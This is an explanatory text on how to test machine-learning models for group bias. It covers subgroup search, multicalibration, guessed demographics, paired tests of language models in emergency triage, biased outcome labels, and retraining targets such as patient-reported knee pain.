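Small groups matter because testing one characteristic at a time can miss a severe problem. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a model that approves every Black man and every White woman, but nobody else. With equal numbers of people in the four groups, the approval rates are:

| | Men | Women | Men and women together |
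|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Black and White together | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose a model accepts every Black man and every White woman but rejects every Black woman and every White man. If the four groups are the same size, separate tests by sex and by race would both show equal acceptance rates of 50%. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering.

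Real cases are less extreme, but Kearns and colleagues found similar problems when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes later experiments in which such problems were widespread even after developers used common methods to make a model fairer.

A tester can also check whether a model does worse on a combined group, such as Black women, than its results by race and by gender would predict. Suppose a speech recogniser's error rate is 5 percentage points higher for women than for men, and 5 points higher for Black speakers than for White speakers. If the two effects added up, the error rate for Black women would be 10 points higher than for White men. If the gap is 20 points instead, something specific to Black women's speech is causing errors, and the developer may need more recordings of Black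 women.

#### Gaps inside a broad category

Averages can also hide gaps within a single racial category. In the United States, "Asian" covers people of Chinese, Indian and Filipino descent, among many others. If a model's sensitivity is 90% for three-quarters of the ill people in a category and 60% for the rest, its sensitivity for the whole category is 82.5%. A tester who sees only that figure might approve the model.

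A single accuracy figure can also hide differences between age groups. In *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, a language model compared pairs of children and chose the one who needed care more urgently. When the pair was an infant and an adolescent, the model was right nearly 90% of the time if the infant was sicker, but only about half the time if the adolescent was.

Testers can reduce the problem by recording detailed categories and merging them only after comparing the model's results for each. Similarly, the FDA's draft test for pulse oximeters requires at least half of the darkest-skinned group to have very dark skin.

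### Searching automatically for groups that fail

A tester can't think of every combination of characteristics in advance. Eighteen yes-or-no characteristics produce 262,144 combinations, and characteristics such as age and income can be divided in many ways. Kearns and colleagues therefore use a learning algorithm to search for the groups that a model treats worst.

One simple method is to train a second model to predict the first model's mistakes. To look for false alarms, the tester uses only people who don't have the condition and trains the second model to predict which of them the first model flagged, based on their personal characteristics. If the second model learns to predict false alarms for a group such as women over 60 in rural areas, the tester has found a group to investigate.

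Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst group is as hard as a standard learning problem that no known algorithm solves quickly in every case. But ordinary learning algorithms often find good answers in practice, and they used such algorithms on crime data to search all the groups that a weighted sum of 18 characteristics could define.

Their measure multiplies the gap by the group's share of the population. A gap of 40 points in a group that makes up 2% of the population counts the same as a gap of 2 points in a group that makes up 40%. This weighting stops the search from flagging chance results in tiny groups, but it also gives small minorities less protection.

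A search through enough subgroups will always find some for which the model appears to perform worse. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% for everyone, and a tester checks 1,000 separate groups with 100 ill people in each. By chance alone, the worst group will typically have a measured sensitivity of about 67%. Kearns and colleagues note that any imperfect model is "unfair" to the set of people it gets wrong. They therefore restrict the search to large groups that a fairly simple rule can define, and criticise an earlier method by Zhang and Neill that searched all possible subsets.

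The most direct safeguard is to search one half of the data and test the suspect group on the other half. If the 67% was due to chance, the group's figure in the second half will probably be close to 80%. When there is too little data to split, the tester can shuffle the model's errors at random among the ill people and repeat the whole search many times to see how bad the worst group usually looks when no real pattern exists. If the original finding is real, the suspect group's result should be worse than the worst group's in at least 95% of the shuffled searches.

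### Multicalibration: correcting one group after another

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues turned this kind of search into a method for improving predictions. A model is multicalibrated if it is approximately calibrated within every group on a long list, and the groups can overlap. The simplest version of their algorithm looks only at average predictions:

1. Start with the same prediction for everyone.
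2. Find a group on the list whose average prediction differs from its observed rate by more than a chosen tolerance.
3. Shift the predictions for everyone in that group by the difference.
4. Repeat until no group on the list is outside the tolerance.

The table shows an invented example with four groups of equal size. The list contains women, men, older people, younger people and older women, and the tolerance is 3 points.

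| | Younger men | Older men | Younger women | Older women | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True risk | 10% | 20% | 20% | 50% | |
| Starting prediction | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 225 |
| Raise women by 10 points | 25% | 25% | 35% | 35% | 175 |
| Lower men by 10 | 15% | 15% | 35% | 35% | 125 |
| Raise older people by 10 | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% | 75 |
| Lower younger people by 10 | 5% | 25% | 25% | 45% | 25 |
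| Raise older women by 5 | 5% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 19 |

After the fourth correction, the average predicted risks are right for women, men, older people and younger people, but the average for older women is still 5 points too low. The last correction fixes that and leaves the averages for all women and all older people 2.5 points too high, which is within the tolerance. The average for younger men is still 5 points too low because they are not on the list.

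The full algorithm does the same for people within a group who have similar scores, because a correct average can hide large errors. For example, if half the members of a group are certain to repay a loan and half are certain not to, a prediction of 50% for everyone is calibrated for the group as a whole. But it is unfair to the reliable borrowers if the data could have identified them.

The process must stop because every correction reduces the average squared error. Shifting the predictions for a group that makes up a share γ of the population by an amount Δ reduces the error by γ × Δ², if the group's observed rate is accurate. For example, raising the predictions for women in the table reduced the error by 0.5 × 10² = 50. If probabilities are written from 0 to 1 and everyone's prediction starts at 0.5, the initial error is at most 0.25. If every group on the list is at least 5% of the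 population and the tolerance is 5 points, each correction reduces the error by at least 0.05 × 0.05² = 0.000125, so there can be at most 2,000 corrections, however many groups are on the list.

The main cost is data. Each correction affects which groups the algorithm checks next, so reusing the same cases risks fitting chance patterns. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this risk with a technique from privacy research. The number of labelled cases their guarantee requires grows in proportion to

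log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

where α is the tolerance and γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Adding more groups of the same size costs little, because the number of groups enters only through its logarithm. Halving γ multiplies the requirement by about 2.8, and halving α multiplies it by about 45. These are upper limits for a mathematical guarantee, so a developer may manage with less. The computing time can also grow in proportion to the number of groups.

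Multicalibration barely reduces accuracy, which makes it attractive compared with corrections that force equal error rates. But it matches predictions to recorded outcomes, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that it does not address unfair data.

### When nobody recorded the group

All these methods except the simplest input audits require data on who belongs to which group, and often nobody has recorded it. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, point out that European data protection law restricts collecting data on ethnicity and religion. Under US rules, lenders are expected to treat applicants fairly without collecting their race. People may also decline to give this information, for example because they fear discrimination.

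Testers then often estimate race from a person's surname and address, much as Elzayn and colleagues did for taxpayers. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname belong to Group B and 60% to Group A. The person lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 3 in every 10,000 members of Group B and 1 in every 10,000 members of Group A. If surname and neighbourhood are independent within each group, the probability that this person belongs to Group B is

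(0.4 × 3) / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) = 67%

A tester who assigns everyone to their most likely group would put this person in Group B, although a third of people with the same surname and neighbourhood don't belong to it.

Such mistakes mix the groups and usually shrink the measured gap between them. Suppose Group B makes up 10% of ill people, and the method assigns 80% of the people in each group correctly. Only 31% of those it assigns to Group B belong there, because Group A is much larger. If the model's true sensitivity is 90% for Group A and 60% for Group B, the tester will measure about 89% and 81%, a gap of about 8 points instead of 30.

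If the mistakes are unrelated to the model's errors within each true group, the tester can correct for them:

measured gap = true gap × (c_A + c_B − 1)

Here c_A and c_B are the shares of people assigned to each group who really belong to it. In the example they are 97% and 31%, so the tester can divide the measured gap by 0.28 to recover the true one. This also makes any chance error in the measured gap more than three times as large.

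The assumption may well be wrong. The method is more likely to misclassify members of Group B who live in mostly Group A neighbourhoods, and these people may be richer and get better care than other members of Group B. Wang and colleagues warn that poor substitutes for group data can make bias look smaller or larger than it is.

*Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information* (Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which wrong gender labels completely hide a gap between men and women. A recruiting tool ranks Bob first, then Charles, Alicia and Clair, so both men are above both women. If the method wrongly labels Charles as female and Clair as male, the order appears to be male, female, female, male, which looks balanced.

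The researchers also prove that without some assumption about the mistakes in guessed labels, a tester can't use them to tell a fair ranking from the most unfair one possible. Suppose the method labels everyone in the top half of a ranking as male and everyone else as female. If the labels are correct, every man ranks above every woman. But the labels might depend only on the scores, while men and women are spread evenly through the ranking. The tester sees the same scores and labels in both cases. Asking even a small random sample of people their gender would help show which is true.

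### Paired tests of language models

Paired tests don't need much data about small groups, because the tester writes the group into each case. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 205 emergency patients' records, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial categories. Removing records with too much missing data left 2,280 cases. The language models they tested rated the urgency of male and female versions differently, and the difference was larger in some racial groups than in others.

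Language models can give different answers to identical questions, so the tester should also repeat some unchanged cases to measure this random variation. The tester should report how often the answer changes and which group the changes favour.

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) asked five language models to rate the urgency of emergency patients on a five-level scale. It used 9,346 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's gender and first name, and collected 374,275 ratings under four kinds of instructions. Changing the gender and name changed the rating in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model. Repeating an identical case changed the rating about 0.4% of the time.

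Nemotron-3-Super changed its ratings most often, at 43.8%, but its changes were almost evenly balanced, with slightly more against men. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its ratings less often, but it rated the female version as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the male version. A test could have missed Nemotron's instability if it reported only the average difference between men and women, or DeepSeek's bias if it reported only the number of changes.

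Removing name, age and gender reduced the rate of changes in Gemini-3-Flash's ratings from 11.7% to 0.5%, with little loss of agreement with the hospital's ratings. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced that agreement for all five and increased the rate of changes for four.

These results show inconsistency, but not which rating was right. Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center addressed this by using patients' later outcomes, as described in UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026). They took emergency records from two American hospitals and paired patients who seemed about equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. Three open-source language models then chose which patient in each pair should have priority. With neutral records, they picked the one who deteriorated well above half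 the time.

The researchers then added a detail to that patient's record and counted how often a model switched to the other patient. They made 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail (Alexander, 2026, *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*). Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department caused harmful switches in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift.

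Stigmatising descriptions did more harm than neutral ones in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But some pairs of descriptions also differed in medical content. One pair was "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". A doctor might reasonably treat those patients differently, so stigma may not explain the whole effect.

The result for race is compatible with the earlier experiment, in which adding the word "Black" made a chest pain case seem more urgent. Jarrett and colleagues looked for changes that moved a deteriorating patient down the queue, and greater urgency would have moved that patient up. The earlier experiment also tested teams of models, and SmarterArticles reports that such teams can treat groups differently even when their members pass the usual checks.

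## How can a model pass its subgroup tests and still be biased?

If recorded outcomes are wrong more often for one group, a subgroup test that relies on them gives the wrong error rates for that group. The hospital software's cost predictions were close to calibrated for each group, yet the software understated Black patients' illness.

The table below gives invented results for two groups of 1,000 people, each with 100 who are ill. Doctors diagnose 90 of the ill people in Group A but only 60 in Group B. The model learned from diagnoses, so in both groups it flags 90% of diagnosed people but only 30% of the ill people doctors miss.

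| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people with a diagnosis | 90 | 60 |
| Ill people without a diagnosis | 10 | 40 |
| Diagnosed people flagged | 81 | 54 |
| Undiagnosed ill people flagged | 3 | 12 |
| Sensitivity, measured on diagnoses | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity to true illness | 84% | 66% |

A tester who has only the diagnoses would report no gap, but the true gap is 18 points. When the model flags ill people who were never diagnosed, the test also counts them as false alarms. Group B has more of these people, so the model seems to raise too many false alarms there. If a developer responded by raising the threshold for Group B, the model would miss even more of the group's ill people.

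### Labels that hide a gap or exaggerate its importance

The measured gap between groups can shrink while the true gap grows. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tests models that mark which pixels of an image belong to an object. The researchers deliberately corrupted the labels so they could score each model against both the corrupted and clean labels. When they raised label corruption from 50% to 75% in a set of face photographs, the gap measured on corrupted labels fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, while the gap measured on clean labels rose from 5.5 to 17.0.

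A different problem arises when another model made the test labels, because mistakes that both models make then count as correct. *False Confidence* (Juni, Feragen and Parikh, 2026) tested a model that outlines the bones and discs of the neck in MRI scans. On 76 scans, its outlines scored an average of 0.897 against experts' labels, where 1 is a perfect match, and 0.973 against labels from a second model, which had learned from some of the same expert labels. The second score was higher because the two models tended to make the same mistakes.

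None of 63 tests for gaps by sex, race or age was significant with the experts' labels, but 11 were significant with the machine-made labels, all of them for age. The age gap was smaller with the machine-made labels, at 0.6 points rather than 2.7, but scores within each age group varied only about a quarter as much, which made a trivial difference statistically detectable. Juni and colleagues advise testers to state where their labels come from and to report the size of a gap as well as its significance.

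### A hiring experiment with corrected labels

Hiring records seldom show what fair decisions would have looked like. To approximate them, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Fairness*, used data from an earlier experiment on age discrimination. The experimenters had sent 40,208 invented résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities. The résumés for each job showed comparable skills and experience but different ages. Employers called back 19% of the younger applicants (about 30) and 14% of the older ones (about 50 or 65).

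Because the experimenters made the age groups equally qualified, employers who ignored age would have called back equal shares of each. Sariola and colleagues used this fact to correct the labels. They trained a model to predict callbacks and used it to estimate each applicant's chances at either age. They then removed callbacks from the younger applicants who seemed to have gained most from their age, and gave callbacks to an equal number of older applicants, until the two rates matched. (The printed procedure picks the older applicants for whom age seemed to matter least. This does not fit the stated aim of correcting decisions in which age was decisive, so it is unclear exactly which labels changed.)

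The researchers then tested a common fairness method, which deletes training examples of older applicants who got no callback until both age groups have the same callback rate. They measured the resulting models' false positive rate, which is how often a model recommended applicants who, according to the labels, should not get a callback. The table shows the rate for younger applicants minus the rate for older ones, in percentage points, so a positive number means the model favours younger applicants.

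| Model and data | Gap on recorded labels | Gap on corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, original data | −3.1 | 4.2 |
| Random forest, discrimination doubled | −3.8 | 13.3 |
| Random forest, Spanish much commoner among the young | −8 | 14.5 |
| Neural network, Spanish much commoner among the young | −11 | 27 |

The method seems to have overcorrected and put younger applicants at a disadvantage when the models are tested on the recorded labels, but the same models still favour younger applicants on the corrected labels. For the last two rows, the researchers imitated ordinary hiring data, in which groups differ in skills that employers want, by resampling the applicants so that 90% of the younger ones and 10% of the older ones spoke Spanish.

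A small example from the paper shows how correcting a few labels can change the result so much. Among applicants who got no callback, a model wrongly recommends 30 of 100 younger people and 20 of 100 older people, so the false positive rates differ by 10 points. Suppose 20 other younger applicants got callbacks because of age discrimination, and the model recommended 15 of them. Relabeling those 20 as "no callback" raises the younger group's false positive rate to 45 out of 120, or 37.5%. Suppose also that 20 of the 100 older applicants should have had a callback, and the model recommended 15 of them. Correcting their labels lowers the older group's rate to 5 out of 80, or 6.25%, and the gap grows to about 31 points.

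Training the random forest on corrected labels as well reduced its gap on the original data from 4.2 points to 1.7 and lowered its AUC by about 1 point. This comparison favours the new method because the same procedure corrected both the training and test labels. The models also predicted callbacks only slightly better than chance, with AUCs of about 58% to 59%. The applicants were invented, so nobody knows how well they would have done the job. The exact gaps are uncertain, but the experiment's design gives good reason to believe that the recorded labels favour younger applicants.

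Sariola and colleagues conclude that equal callback rates in the training data are not enough to make a model fair. They recommend looking at the causes of a disparity as well as its size, and collecting data through experiments like this one, which can identify when discrimination occurred.

*ABCFair* (2024) supports their warning without relying on a statistical correction. It uses records of 856 school pupils, with both their actual results and other people's predictions of those results. The researchers trained models on the predictions, which they assumed to be more biased, and applied ten fairness methods. Methods that balanced accuracy and fairness better on the predictions did worse on the actual results. On the actual results, making a model fairer also tended to make it more accurate.

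### When a model treats equal cases equally but fails the test

Subgroup tests can also find a gap between groups when the model's predictions are correct. Suppose a model predicts everyone's risk of a disease exactly, and a hospital examines everyone whose risk is above 10%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People above the threshold | 100, each with a 72% risk | 100, each with a 27% risk |
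| People below the threshold | 900, each with a 2% risk | 900, each with a 2% risk |
| Ill people flagged | 72 | 27 |
| Ill people missed | 18 | 18 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |

The scores are correct and the hospital applies the same threshold to both groups, but sensitivity is 20 points lower in Group B because more of Group A's ill people had obvious warning signs. To reach 80% sensitivity in Group B, the hospital would have to examine about 450 low-risk people in that group while turning away people in Group A with the same 2% risk.

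Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. A double standard would appear in how the model treats people near the threshold (the margin), but an error rate also depends on how far everyone else is from it. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that differences in error rates therefore reflect the groups' risks more than the quality of the decisions.

The same figures can fit opposite kinds of discrimination. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives a hypothetical example in which police search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. These figures fit a police force that searches red drivers on weaker evidence, searching them when their chance of carrying contraband is above 30% and blue drivers when it is above 35%. They fit equally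 well if the threshold for blue drivers is only 25%, which means blue drivers are searched on weaker evidence, as long as guilty and innocent drivers are easier to tell apart in the blue group. Using data on 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina, the paper also found that comparing how often searches find contraband could mislead in practice.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, analyse several simple ways in which groups can differ, such as having different inputs or different rates of disease. In each case, even the best possible model may perform better for some groups than for others. Pfohl and colleagues therefore consider equal performance an unreliable sign of fairness, even with unlimited, representative data.

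They suggest adding a controlled comparison. The tester gives more weight to some people in the whole population, so that its mix of cases matches the group's, and then calculates

difference = group's result − reweighted population's result

In the earlier skin cancer example, the model's sensitivity was 69% for dark-skinned patients because they had more of the rarer cancers, which it often misses. Reweighting all patients to match that mix of cancers also gives 69%, so the mix explains the whole gap.

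A zero does not prove that the model is good. The model might miss the rarer cancers because its developers collected too few pictures of them, a problem they could fix. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their method can't always separate this kind of failure from a difference that even the best model would show. They recommend using the method in addition to the ordinary subgroup test. It also assumes accurate labels, so it would not reveal the gap in the first table of this section.

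### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Selective labels can distort subgroup tests too. As with ordinary tax audits and arterial blood tests, an earlier decision determines whose outcomes anyone sees.

Developers of medical models often assume that untested patients are healthy. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, checked whether this assumption could affect racial groups differently. They matched Black and White emergency visits at two American hospitals by age, sex, main complaint and urgency. At the Boston hospital, doctors ordered blood cultures, which detect serious infections, in 10.3% of White patients' visits and 9.5% of Black patients' visits. They ordered troponin, a test for heart damage, less often for White patients (17.2% of visits) than for Black patients (19.3%). The other hospital showed similar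 patterns.

A model that learned from the culture results could therefore understate Black patients' risk of infection, and a test using the same labels would have the same error. The differences are small, though, and the study did not measure their effect on any model. The study also can't show whether doctors tested one group too little or the other too much.

*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) warns that evaluating a model only on tested people can give highly misleading results, especially about fairness. Suppose each group has 100 ill people, and doctors test 80 of them in Group A and 50 in Group B. If the model flags 90% of the tested ill people in both groups, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 72% to 92% in Group A and from 45% to 95% in Group B, depending on how many of the untested ill people it flags.

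*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a second model to fill in the missing outcomes, which helps only if that model is right about people whose outcomes weren't observed. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that without an assumption about those outcomes, the data give only a range for accuracy and fairness. *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (2023) proposes narrowing the range using known facts about the field.

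### Teams of language models

A system built from several models can pass group-by-group accuracy tests while its decisions depend on a patient's race. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested such systems on 120 real emergency cases, each written in versions that differed only in the patient's stated race. Each system was a team of five copies of one language model. The copies rated the patient's urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5, then debated for two rounds, in which they read some or all of each other's answers. A last step produced one decision from their final answers. The study covered all 20 combinations of five models and four communication patterns.

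Accuracy was almost the same for both races. No model's average error against the hospital's own ratings differed by more than 0.034 levels between the Black and White versions. Yet in all 20 combinations, the teams rated the Black versions as more urgent on average, by a small margin of 0.019 to 0.069 levels. This is the experiment described earlier, in which 57 of 60 runs favoured the Black version. Each run's result was an average over all 120 cases, so the Black version was not necessarily favoured for every patient.

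Reading the teams' explanations would not have revealed the pattern. In another experiment with two of the models, the decision changed with race in 62 of 720 pairs of runs, and none of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race. Removing every racial term before the final step barely helped, because race had already affected the ratings which that step combined. Telling the models to correct their own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations.

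Wang and colleagues stress that every model had at least one communication pattern that preserved or enlarged its gap. But debate narrowed the gap in 7 of the 20 combinations, and the average gap across all 20 was 0.044 levels both before and after debate. The evidence that teams fail to remove their members' bias is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they amplify it.

A paired test of a single model would have revealed the racial gap, since the models already showed it when they answered alone. Such a test might still miss problems that arise only when models work together. In one arrangement, a tendency to order more scans for men appeared during the debate but was gone by the final decision. The researchers recommend running the whole system on each version of a case and comparing the final decisions.

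### Testing against better evidence

The best remedy is an outcome measured independently of the proxy. UK Biobank, a large British health study, took blood from all its participants when they enrolled, whether or not a doctor saw any need. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, compared the results for 186,449 participants with their medical records. The records showed no diagnosis or treatment for 19% of those whose blood values were in the range for diabetes, 32% of those in the range for chronic kidney disease and 62% of those in the range for anaemia.

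Among participants with anaemia-range values, 57% of non-white participants already had a record of the condition, compared with 36% of white participants. Records were missing more often for white participants, contrary to what the hospital spending case might suggest. A tester therefore can't assume that records understate illness most in the group that is usually at a disadvantage.

The choice of outcome also changed which model looked best. The researchers trained several models on different labels to find people with undiagnosed anaemia. The model that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at identifying people whose blood already showed anaemia. However, a single abnormal result is not a diagnosis. Of 452 people in the study with unrecorded anaemia-range values who were retested some years later, only 26% were still in that range.

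Where no such data exist, a tester can measure the true outcome in a random sample, as in a dataset audit. The sample must include people the model did not flag. Suppose the model in the first table also flags 9 healthy people in Group B, which makes 75 flagged people in all. The tester examines all 75 and finds 66 ill, then examines a random fifth of the other 925 people and finds 7 ill, which suggests about 35 missed cases in total. The estimated sensitivity is 66 / (66 + 35) = 65%, close to the true 66%. With only 7 missed cases in the sample, the true figure could plausibly be from about 50% to 80%, but all of this range is well below the 90% measured on diagnoses.

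If measuring the true outcome is impossible, the tester can ask how wrong the labels would have to be to reverse the finding. This is called sensitivity analysis, which has nothing to do with a model's sensitivity. In the first table, the model flags 54 of the 60 diagnosed people in Group B. If h more people are ill but undiagnosed, and the model misses them all, its true sensitivity is

54 / (60 + h)

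With h = 8, this falls to 79%. So if Group A's records are complete, eight missed diagnoses among 1,000 people could hide a gap of more than 10 points in results that look equal. The tester can then ask doctors whether eight is realistic.

*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) applied this idea to COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. COMPAS appears calibrated by race when the outcome is a new arrest. But it would fail the calibration test if as few as 20 White defendants, all with the same risk score, had reoffended without being caught. When the researchers ruled out such extreme concentrations, the number rose to 30.

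The analysis can also cast doubt on an apparent bias. A tool that the researchers built from Pennsylvania sentencing data seemed to overstate White offenders' risk, but that result could disappear if 6.9% of the White offenders who reoffended had escaped arrest.

These calculations assume that arrests capture all reoffending by Black defendants, though the researchers show how to remove this assumption. The direction of the error also matters. White offenders may be more likely to escape arrest for drug crimes, but the earlier study of violent crime generally found the opposite for assault and robbery.

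Small errors can matter in many other datasets. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, examined 14 datasets that fairness researchers often use, and judged that 69% had a biased proxy target and 85% left out part of the relevant population. In one example on income data, they allowed for up to 5% wrong labels and 5% missing people. In the worst case, the gap in error rates could be as large as mathematically possible, so the original test result was almost uninformative. Comparisons of how often a model selects each group were less sensitive to these errors because they depend less on the labels, but they can't show whether the model selected the right people.

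Such worst cases may be very unlikely, and extra assumptions can rule many of them out. But an unrealistic assumption can make a fragile result look robust. Fawkes and colleagues therefore advise testers to start with as few assumptions as possible and add others one at a time, to see which ones the conclusion depends on.

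## What repairs a biased target?

The most direct repair is to train the model on a better record of the true outcome, such as illness instead of medical spending, or total unpaid tax instead of errors in tax credits. When no better record exists, developers can correct the one they have, but only if they know from another source how its errors differ between groups. They can also include each person's group as an input, which removes some errors but can worsen the effect of a biased target. Restricting the inputs, as the admissions rubric did, limits how much bias the model learns but leaves the target unchanged.

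### Learning from patients' pain

Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4 by the damage visible on an X-ray. This scale, called the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, dates from the 1950s and is based on studies of White British people. Black patients in the United States report more pain than other patients with the same grade. The cause could be something outside the knee, such as stress, or damage inside it that the grade doesn't measure. Surgery can help only with damage inside the knee.

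In 2021, Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict patients' own pain scores from their X-rays. They used data from 4,172 people in an American study of knee osteoarthritis, with 2,877 for training and the other 1,295 for testing. The pain score comes from a questionnaire and runs from 0 (extreme pain) to 100 (none).

The researchers then fitted a linear model that predicts pain from a person's group and one measure of damage. The group's coefficient is the pain gap that remains between people with equal damage. The table gives the gaps in points.

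| Groups compared | No adjustment | Equal radiologist's grade | Equal network score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The radiologists' grade, which used an old scale for reading X-rays, accounted for 9% of the racial gap, while the network's score accounted for 43% (95% confidence interval 33% to 56%). Radiologists' ratings of MRI scans also explained little of the gap. Among the 22% of observations that also had an MRI scan, those ratings explained 2%, compared with 52% for the network.

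Neither measure predicts an individual's pain well. The grade explained 10% of the variation between people and the network 16%.

A new measure could still change who gets surgery. The researchers simulated a rule that offers knee replacement to people with severe pain and severe damage. When they replaced the grade with the network's score, while classifying the same number of knees as severely damaged, the share of Black patients' knees eligible for surgery rose from 11% to 22%. The simulation does not show what surgeons would decide, or whether the additional operations would relieve pain.

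### Is reported pain a proxy too?

Reported pain is also a proxy if the true outcome is damage that treatment could repair, because reported pain depends on a person's circumstances. *Elucidating factors contributing to disparities in pain-related experiences among adults* (Mickle, Domenico and colleagues, 2023) studied 468 people with knee pain. Income, neighbourhood, stress, social support and similar factors together explained 22% of the variation in one pain measure and 16% in another. A model trained on reported pain might therefore count the effects of poverty as knee damage.

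The network is partly protected from this because its only input is the X-ray. Two people with identical X-rays get the same score, however stressful their lives are. Their circumstances can affect the score only if the image contains information about those circumstances, as in the formula for inherited error. This is a real possibility, since networks can identify race from medical scans.

Pierson and colleagues found that the score still predicted pain among people of the same race, income and education level. A one-point difference in predicted pain went with a 0.83-point difference in reported pain, compared with 0.94 without those controls. Most of the signal therefore does not come from recognising a person's group, but this result does not rule out that group recognition helped narrow the racial gap.

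In another experiment, they retrained the network without any Black patients, so it could not learn that Black patients report more pain. It still explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the radiologists' grade, which suggests that the X-rays contain signs of painful damage that the grade misses. Networks trained on equally large but diverse samples explained 4.9 times as much on average. These networks may have learned about kinds of damage that are more common in Black patients, or they may have learned to recognise race, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

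In *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, Grote and Keeling (2022) object that the study gives no causal explanation of the pain gap. Nobody knows which features of the knee the network uses. Grote and Keeling also consider the possibility, which they call speculative, that such a network works better for Black patients than for White patients. They argue that it could still be used if the decisions doctors reach with its help are fair.

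#### What has followed

Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023) trained a similar network in *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*, and it explained 14% of the variation in pain. Of 710 painful knees that radiologists had graded 0, the network classified just over half as painful. However, at a nearby cut-off it correctly classified only about 60% of painful knees and 60% of the others. The study used the same American dataset and did not compare racial groups, so it does not independently confirm the earlier result.

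More independent evidence comes from Emory University's health system. *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) used an algorithm to sort 20,030 patients into three clusters by age, X-ray damage, pain and other illnesses. One cluster had severe pain, averaging 8.1 out of 10, but only moderate damage on X-rays. Black patients made up 54% of that cluster and about 30% of each of the others.

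Patients in the high-pain cluster had knee replacements at a lower rate than those in the cluster with the most visible damage, even after adjustment for pain, X-ray grade, age, sex and race. This fits the concern that relying on the standard grade keeps some Black patients in severe pain from getting surgery. But the study did not test a model trained on pain, and it cannot show that the patients who missed surgery would have benefited from it.

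### Comparing targets before choosing one

Developers can compare possible targets before they build the final model. Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Interactive Target Variable Definition*, present FairTargetSim, an open-source tool that lets users define their own targets and simulates how the choice affects fairness. They demonstrate it on hiring, where managers may disagree about what makes a good employee. The tool is meant for both developers and people without technical training.

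A simulation can show that two definitions of a good employee select different people, but not which definition is right. The hospital experiment with three targets had the same limit. Still, the comparison makes an employer choose a target openly, when it might otherwise have used whatever column was already in its database.

### Modelling how the record went wrong

When only the proxy is available, a developer can model its errors. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024) do this with a model they call hierarchical because it has two linked layers. One layer describes how the unseen true outcome depends on the inputs, and the other describes how the proxy depends on the true outcome and the inputs. The model is Bayesian, so the developer first states which values are plausible for each unknown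 quantity, then uses the data to narrow them down.

Their first example is a simulation of offending and arrests. In simplified form, if X is the level of policing in a person's neighbourhood, the layers are

offending = βX + random variation

arrests = αX + γ × offending + random variation

Here β describes how offending varies with the level of policing, α is the effect of policing on arrests among people who offend equally, and γ is the effect of offending on arrests. Putting the first equation into the second gives

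arrests = (α + γβ)X + random variation

The relation between policing and arrests therefore determines only the sum α + γβ. Suppose that sum is 0.5 and γ is 0.5. People might offend equally everywhere, with policing producing the whole difference in arrests (β = 0, α = 0.5), or offending might produce the whole difference, with policing having no effect of its own (β = 1, α = 0). Both explanations fit equally well, and a larger sample would not distinguish them.

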